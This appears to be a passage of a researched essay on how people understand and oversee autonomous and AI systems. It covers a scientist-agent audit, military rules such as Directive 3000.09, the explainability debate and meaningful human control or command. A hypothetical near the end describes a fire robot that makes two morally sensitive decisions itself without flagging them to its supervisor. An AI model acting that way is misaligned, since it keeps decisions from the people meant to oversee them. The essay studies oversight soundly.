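The corrections are the most useful part for studying understanding because each one marks a point where somebody was wrong. In 146 of the 392 corrections, only a belief had to change. The scientist introduced 21 of the errors, and the agents caught 19 of those. In one case, the scientist said no data had been collected yet, and the lead agent pointed to the files.

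The scientist in turn caught errors that the agents had missed. In one session, the scientist set the smallest distance between measurements to 0.01 millimetres. The lead agent confirmed the setting, but checked only what the system was supposed to do. The scientist noticed on a plot that the measured points still lay on a grid of 0.05 millimetres, and another agent found and corrected the fault in the code.

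### How far the raters agreed

An audit of this kind depends on judgement, so Luthra and colleagues had two people and two models from another company repeat samples of the work. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. For example, the two people chose the same purpose for 57 per cent of 60 messages, while chance alone would have produced about 19 per cent. That is 38 of the 81 percentage points available above chance, a kappa of 0.47.

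| Judgement | The two people | Audit and each person | Audit and each outside model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose of a message | 0.47 | 0.44, 0.48 | 0.68, 0.71 |
| Whether a routine message needed interpretation | 0.22 | 0.16, 0.36 | 0.60, 0.53 |
| Whether an event concerned running the system or the science and methods | Only one person rated | 0.65 | 0.91, 0.91 |

The audit's labels for the purpose of a message matched each person's labels about as well as the people's labels matched each other. The sample deliberately included 17 hard cases, so agreement on ordinary messages may be higher. The people's initials match those of two of the paper's authors, who presumably knew the categories well, so outsiders might have agreed less.

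The models agreed with one another much more than with the people, possibly because they applied the written definitions more consistently. When judging whether a message needed interpretation, the models counted any message that contained some interpretation, while the people tended to count only messages that were mostly interpretation. But models can share a mistake, just as teammates can, and their agreement doesn't rule that out.

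Whole chains of events are harder to judge than single messages, because one wrong link makes the chain fail. The human rater accepted 18 of 21 correction chains but only 8 of 13 randomly chosen decision chains. Each outside model accepted 12 of those 13 decision chains, but agreed with the human rater on only 7. These samples are too small for a precise error rate, but they suggest that a single chain is not reliable enough to decide who was responsible for a mistake. The overall pattern is more reliable. When the researchers kept only the decision chains that both outside models accepted, the share of decisions that drew on someone else's input fell from 42–52 per cent to 37–46 per cent.

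The study covers one scientist, one laboratory and one set of agents, and it shows only the understanding that people and agents put into words. If the scientist approved a plan, the record shows the approval, but not whether the scientist understood the plan or simply trusted the agent. Counting corrections also misses errors that nobody noticed. Researchers could detect some of what the record misses by pausing such a session to ask the scientist SAGAT questions, then using the record to trace the source of any wrong answers.

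A fire crew would leave a much less complete record. The X-ray team worked through typed messages and code, but firefighters point, nod and walk towards a noise. A brigade could still combine the robot's log with the radio recording, which would contain the leader's call about the rear staircase and no reply from the operator. An investigator could not tell from that silence whether the operator had missed the call or had heard it without realising that it left the corridor empty.

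## Military requirements and the dispute over explainability

When a machine carries a weapon, a gap in the record could leave nobody able to establish who was responsible for a death, whereas a fire brigade can treat such a gap as a lesson for the next drill. Armed forces have therefore written rules about who has to understand these machines before anyone uses them. The rules rely mostly on training and testing and only a little on explanations, and there is a serious argument for this emphasis.

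### What the American directive requires

The main American text is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), or Directive 3000.09. It covers autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets on their own once activated, and semi-autonomous weapons, which should attack only targets that an operator has selected. It binds the department's staff but is not a law, so the department can rewrite it. In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary can also waive the senior review that many autonomous weapons must pass. The directive does not cover unarmed machines, so an army that bought the fire robot to search buildings would not have to apply it, even though soldiers' lives might depend on the robot.

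The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a human "in the loop", meaning a person who approves each attack, though people often assume it does. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, an article from the Washington think tank CSIS, pointed out that the earlier version did not require this either. A commander might exercise judgement in advance, by deciding where and for how long to switch the weapon on. The weapon must then complete its attacks within the time and area the commander intended, or else stop or ask for further input.

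The requirements for understanding are scattered through the text, but they fit into one table.

| Who | What they must understand | How the department checks |
|---|---|---|
| Designers and testers | How the weapon behaves in realistic conditions and against an enemy who adapts, including behaviour nobody planned | Checks of hardware and software, then realistic trials, then more tests after changes |
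| Operators | What they have to do and what the weapon will do, its current status, and how to switch functions on and off | The armed services certify operators' training. In a senior review, officials also verify that the interface is clear |
| Commanders | How the weapon's autonomy works, and what it can and cannot do in realistic conditions | The services periodically review training and doctrine. In a senior review, officials verify that commanders use them |
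| Investigators (not named as such) | The technologies and data sources, which relevant staff must be able to audit and explain | No specific test |

The directive behind the last row requires technologies and data sources that are "explainable by relevant personnel". The weapon does not have to explain itself if staff can explain it, so an engineer with good documentation and a log could satisfy this requirement.

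The directive also sets no minimum standard for how well people must understand a weapon. Before a weapon under senior review enters service, three officials must verify that its interface, training and doctrine let people exercise judgement. They could base this on a test like SAGAT or on an experienced officer's impression. After each software update, testers must check that the change has not damaged critical safety features and study any new state the weapon can enter, but the directive does not require a fresh check of what crews believe about the weapon.

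Operator-supervised weapons that defend a base against sudden missile attacks do not need the senior review. This exemption would probably cover a Patriot battery, although the general requirements for a clear interface and trained operators would still apply.

A separate manual, DoDM 5000.101, covers operational and live-fire testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) quotes the manual's definition of AI, which includes machines that only make predictions or recommendations. Under this definition, a program that ranks targets for people to approve would count as AI, whether or not anyone classed it as a weapon.

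### Changes in 2026

On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the department to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days (by 3 September) and to review it every year. A newer version may therefore have replaced the 2023 wording.

The memorandum requires national security agencies to adopt AI that is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". It does not mention explainability or transparency. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action. A crew could do this with a system whose reasoning nobody understands, if they can see an error developing and have time to stop it. With a weapon that acts within seconds, they might learn of the error only from its outcome. The memorandum also orders officials to write standard methods for testing AI, which could supply the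 pass marks the directive lacks.

The Senate Armed Services Committee has tried to put part of the policy into law. Its draft defence bill for 2027 would require the department to ensure that personnel exercise appropriate levels of human judgement, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. If Congress enacted this requirement, a later administration could not drop it just by rewriting a directive.

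Another dispute concerns what counts as a weapon. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, published after the memorandum, argues that the directive should cover any software that can select targets and direct an attack without further human intervention, because the decision to strike is moving from the drone to the software that commands it. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* argues for tightening the existing definitions instead. Even the broader definition would leave out a program that only recommends targets, as Maven reportedly did before the strike at Minab. The 2023 text covers finding and prioritising targets when a semi-autonomous weapon does this. But if the department treats a recommendation program as an intelligence tool, the requirement for an understandable interface may not apply to it.

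### NATO, Britain and the United Nations

NATO adopted its principles for responsible use of AI in 2021 and revised them in 2024. They include explainability and traceability, which call for AI that people can appropriately understand and review. The NATO standard for responsibility, as quoted by the Australian Army's professional development website, The Cove, calls for appropriate judgement and care and says that "clear human responsibility shall apply". The principles are political commitments, which members put into practice through their own rules.

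British rules go further in one respect. Joint Service Publication 936, the Ministry of Defence's November 2024 policy on dependable AI, binds people working in defence and requires "appropriate human oversight". It implements ethical principles from 2022, one of which is that relevant individuals must appropriately understand both AI-enabled systems and their outputs. Designers have to plan for this from the start. The principle applies to AI throughout defence, so it would cover an unarmed robot. It applies to individual outputs, such as the robot's report of a heat source, as well as to how the system works in general.

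A United Nations group of government experts has discussed autonomous weapons for years without producing a binding agreement. As of March 2026, international forums had not agreed on a definition of such weapons (Congressional Research Service, 2026). Hepworth and colleagues report that the group has moved from the phrase "meaningful human control" to "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The new phrase is wording for states to negotiate over and has no legal force of its own.

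States already have binding duties under the laws of war. For example, the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions prohibits indiscriminate attacks, and its Article 36 requires its parties to review whether a new weapon would be lawful. These rules do not mention explanations, but a reviewer may have trouble applying them to a machine nobody can explain.

The word "appropriate" appears in the American, NATO and British standards and, in a longer form, in the UN group's wording. The word is reasonable because the crew of a missile-defence gun need to know different things from a commander choosing a building to strike. But it also makes a breach hard to prove, because even if an investigator shows that a crew misunderstood a weapon, the army can reply that the crew's understanding was appropriate to their role.

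### Predictable and understandable machines

*The Black Box, Unlocked* (Holland Michel, 2020), a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, distinguishes predictability from understandability, which policy debates often conflate. A machine is predictable if it does what people expect and understandable if people can grasp why it acts as it does, and it can have either quality without the other.

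A system can be predictable without being understandable. Suppose a neural network on a minehunting vessel marks the same kinds of object as mines in every trial. The crew can predict what it will mark, but its engineers may not be able to tell which features it uses. Conversely, suppose a missile circles over an area and attacks the first radar that transmits on certain frequencies. Anyone can understand that rule, but the crew that launched it cannot foresee which radar it will hit, because that depends on who switches one on after the launch.

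The two cases need different remedies. A smaller search area and a shorter flight would limit where the missile could strike, while a better explanation of its logic would not tell the crew where it will strike. The minehunter's crew need to know whether it will perform as well in waters where nobody has tested it.

Trials can measure predictability, within limits. If a weapon made a serious error in 1 of every 100 uses, it would have about a 5 per cent chance of completing 300 trials without one (0.99³⁰⁰). Completing 300 trials without a serious error is therefore fairly good evidence that the error rate is below 1 per cent, but only in conditions like those of the trials. If all 300 took place in clear weather, they provide little evidence of how the weapon would perform in fog.

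William Boothby, a retired legal officer of the Royal Air Force, raises the same difficulty in the Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026). A system may have reached the right answers in tests for the wrong reasons, and the same logic could later produce a disastrously wrong answer. The minehunter's network might have learned to recognise the sand around the practice mines instead of the mines. More trials on the same seabed would not expose this, but an engineer who could see which features the network used might notice it at once.

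### Wood's case for close teaming

In the sand example, an engineer uses the explanation. This fits the philosopher Nathan Wood's argument in *Explainable AI in the military domain* (2024) that explainability mainly helps people who design AI systems or find out why they went wrong. The soldiers who use a system need to know when it will work and when it will fail. They can learn this without knowing why, just as weapons training teaches people a weapon's limits without making them engineers.

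Wood reaches this conclusion by narrowing the cases where explainability could matter. Many autonomous weapons contain no AI, such as some missiles that home on radar signals and some close-range guns that pick out threats by speed and heading. Other weapons use AI simple enough for people to follow. Some AI is opaque but does a job where Wood thinks mistakes about the target are unlikely. Wood's example is a DARPA programme whose AI pilots reliably beat human pilots in several aspects of dogfighting. The remaining cases are opaque systems in jobs where a mistake could easily kill the wrong people.

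For these systems, Wood recommends closely knit teams in which people learn to predict and respond to the machine, as the military has long done with animals. The handler of an explosives-detection dog cannot ask it for reasons. But after months of working together, the handler can usually tell a real find from a distraction and knows when the dog is too tired to be reliable, so an army can use the dog responsibly without knowing how it recognises a smell.

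Wood also thinks explanations could do harm. People may assume that using a system with explanations carries less risk of error. Procurement officials might treat explainability as a formality and put less effort into training people and machines together. This worry is plausible because people in earlier experiments were satisfied with false explanations and reassured by tidy summaries.

Wood's argument has weak points even for systems that are not opaque. The Patriot's criteria for classifying missiles were simple and explicit, yet they misled the crew in Kuwait, so a system that its engineers understand may still surprise its users. Wood would presumably blame the training, and would be partly right. But Wood also assumes that designers will act in good faith and set weapons to miss some real targets in order to avoid false ones, and the Army had done the opposite with the Patriot.

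The experimental evidence on users is mixed. Explanations slowed the expert Minecraft players, as Wood might expect, but in the convoy experiment one short reason helped people reject bad advice. The convoy participants were users, not designers, and had no time to build a close partnership with the agent.

### Unfamiliar situations, single attacks and inquiries

What a team learns in training is most reliable in situations that resemble the training. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, describes a battle that was very different from training. In August 2009, Ramos's US Ranger platoon was twenty hours into a firefight in the mountains of Afghanistan. Radio intercepts suggested that the enemy was closing in, snipers reported movement and a machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised them to fire, they fired at the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded.

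Ramos concludes that people should keep the decision to kill in close ground combat, because a machine compares what it senses with learned patterns and does not judge intent. This argument is about who decides, not about explanations, but the case also bears on Wood's proposal. The soldiers were elite and trusted one another, and their closeness did not prevent the mistake. Ramos thinks an AI that combined the sensor reports and flagged contradictions might have helped. In an unfamiliar situation, the machine has no track record for people to rely on, but if they know what its conclusion rests on, they can at least check whether that still holds.

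The comparison with animals is also weaker in such situations. People have lived with dogs for thousands of years and can guess what will frighten or distract them. A neural network may fail because of a pattern in an image that no person would notice, and a software update can make a crew's months of experience with the network out of date.

Another reply comes from the law, which requires a commander to judge before each attack whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. If a targeting program is right 97 times in 100, the commander cannot tell from that record alone whether a particular building is one of the three mistakes. The commander needs to know why the program selected the building, how old the pictures are and who is likely to be inside.

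Boothby doubts that the law requires an explanation of everything. In his view, commanders may assume that a weapon issued by their state is lawful, provided they stay within the state's limits on its use. Most of the burden then falls on the state's testers and legal reviewers, which is close to Wood's position. Boothby expects states to treat trustworthiness as a matter of degree and to set higher thresholds for more dangerous uses, perhaps ten on a scale of zero to ten for a decision to use a nuclear weapon.

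Boothby also wants testers to check that a system reliably warns its operator when it is not working as designed. They would need a list of everything that could make it go wrong, from enemy hacking to a misread task. For a system that learned its behaviour from data, nobody could be sure the list was complete. The suggestion is still useful, because a warning that the system has left its tested conditions would help even an operator who understands nothing else about it.

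After an attack goes wrong, an inquiry has to find out what happened and who should answer for it. Boothby thinks the main difference between human and machine error is that others can usually work out why a person made a mistake and learn from it, while with AI it may be impossible to identify the fault in time, or at all. Wood could accept most of this, since investigators are troubleshooters of a kind. But investigators can only use what the system recorded, so designers may need to make it store the evidence behind a recommendation even if the commander never looks at the reasons for it.

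Explanations generated afterwards are less reliable. *Through a Glass, Darkly* (Marijan, 2025) describes surrogate models, such as decision trees that imitate neural networks, and notes that some critics think they provide only an "ersatz understanding". Marijan also distinguishes internal transparency, which informs an army's own personnel, from external transparency, which informs other states and the public. Armed forces are much more willing to provide internal transparency, so outside investigators may get neither the explanation nor the log.

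Marijan asks whether a commander needs to understand how each node of an AI system connects to the others. The replies to Wood give no reason to think so. They call for the evidence behind a recommendation, its likely consequences, a warning when conditions are unfamiliar, and a record that can be consulted later. Wood is probably right that soldiers don't need to know how the network works internally, but wrong if this means that training can replace information about the specific case they face.

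### Meaningful human control

Much of this debate is about "meaningful human control", a phrase that began in discussions of autonomous weapons. The idea is that people and institutions should stay in control of such systems, and so remain morally responsible for what they do. In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for it, which Verhagen adopts.

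The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances. A robot that keeps climbing towards a heat source after the commander has called everyone out from under a weakening roof fails this condition, even if it explains its actions well. A person does not have to approve every step, so a robot that turned back by itself because it recognised the danger to the crew would satisfy the condition.

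The tracing condition requires at least one person who designs or works with the system to have a proper moral and technical understanding of its behaviour, capabilities and possible effects, so that people can trace its actions to someone who could have foreseen them. This is a low bar, because a designer in an office could meet it even if nobody at the fire understood the robot.

The two conditions do not provide a way of measuring control. Verhagen developed one for an arrangement at fires in which a robot makes ordinary decisions itself and hands a human operator the moral ones, such as whether to risk firefighters' lives to reach a victim. The robot would recognise moral decisions from features such as the number of victims, how long the fire has burned and the risk of collapse, weighted according to people's answers to questionnaires. The operator would also supervise the robot and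 could overrule it.

The arrangement depends on the robot recognising which decisions are morally sensitive. Suppose 20 of the 200 decisions in a search are morally sensitive and the robot recognises 18 of them. It hands those over and makes the other two itself without flagging them. The supervisor would have to spot these two among the 182 decisions the robot kept, and people are bad at that kind of monitoring.

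To work out how to measure control in this arrangement, Verhagen held a focus group with five experts. In the resulting method, people work with the robot in a simulation. Researchers record the participants' situation awareness and performance, and collect the participants' views during and after the task. They then interview the participants about what caused the outcomes and how the arrangement could improve.

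The interviews matter because a good outcome does not prove that anyone was in control. An operator might approve a rescue within two seconds, without checking the risk of collapse, and the roof might happen to hold. The experts regarded control as a spectrum, so the method can also show that one design gives people more control than another. However, the method rests on the views of only five people and does not establish how much control is enough.

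Verhagen then used the method to study how much autonomy an agent should have in morally sensitive situations and what it should explain. The findings suggest that people take on more moral responsibility when the agent explains the possible consequences of a decision. If the agent explains, for example, that entering a room could save two people but expose the crew to a collapse, people would find it hard to treat the choice as a technical detail.

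These explanations described what might happen, not how the agent had reached its conclusions. A commander also has to weigh such consequences before an attack, so the finding supports the legal reply to Wood better than it supports explainable AI in general. But a person who accepts responsibility may still decide badly. If the agent's forecast leaves out a victim, the person may feel fully responsible for a choice the forecast had distorted. An army could also misuse the effect by having a machine list the risks so that the operator takes the blame for a decision they had no time to consider.

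### From control to command

Hepworth and colleagues think armed forces should aim for "meaningful human command" instead of "meaningful human control." They argue that meaningful human control assumes machines with little autonomy and people who manage them closely. As one person directs more machines, and the machines do more complex work, an army that kept such control would lose much of the advantage of having them.

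The proposal relies on a distinction in Australian military doctrine between command and control. Commanders have authority, responsibility and accountability, and their work is to decide and lead. Control is narrower and concerns how subordinates carry out orders. Many Western armies practise "mission command", which goes back to the Prussian army. A commander states an operation's purpose, intended result and acceptable risk, and subordinates decide how to achieve that result. Hepworth and colleagues would extend this approach to machines.

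At the fire, the commander would give the robot an order instead of choosing its route or approving its move to the stairs. The order might be to clear the ground floor before anyone goes up, accept damage to the robot but not injury to the crew, and report any room left unsearched. If the robot could follow such an order, the commander would have less to monitor and need fewer explanations during the search.

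The criticism applies to rules that require a person to approve each action, but much less to the tracking condition. A robot that follows the commander's intent meets that condition because it responds to human reasons, so good command over a machine might be a form of meaningful human control. British policy already combines the two ideas in seeking "meaningful human control… through context-appropriate human involvement".

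It is harder to see how a machine could be a full subordinate. Mission command depends on mutual trust, shared understanding and disciplined initiative. Hepworth and colleagues themselves answer "Yes and No" on whether machines can meet several of mission command's principles, depending on the machine's role and the situation. A human subordinate can object that an order makes no sense, and may face punishment for carrying out an unlawful one. A robot cannot be punished, so accountability stays with people who, under mission command, have deliberately given up control of the details.

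Command would therefore reduce the need for explanations during an operation but increase what the commander has to know beforehand. A robot that can repeat an order correctly may still fail to act on the intent behind it. Testers could change the commander's intent halfway through an exercise, as happens when the roof begins to weaken, and see whether the robot's next move changes with it.
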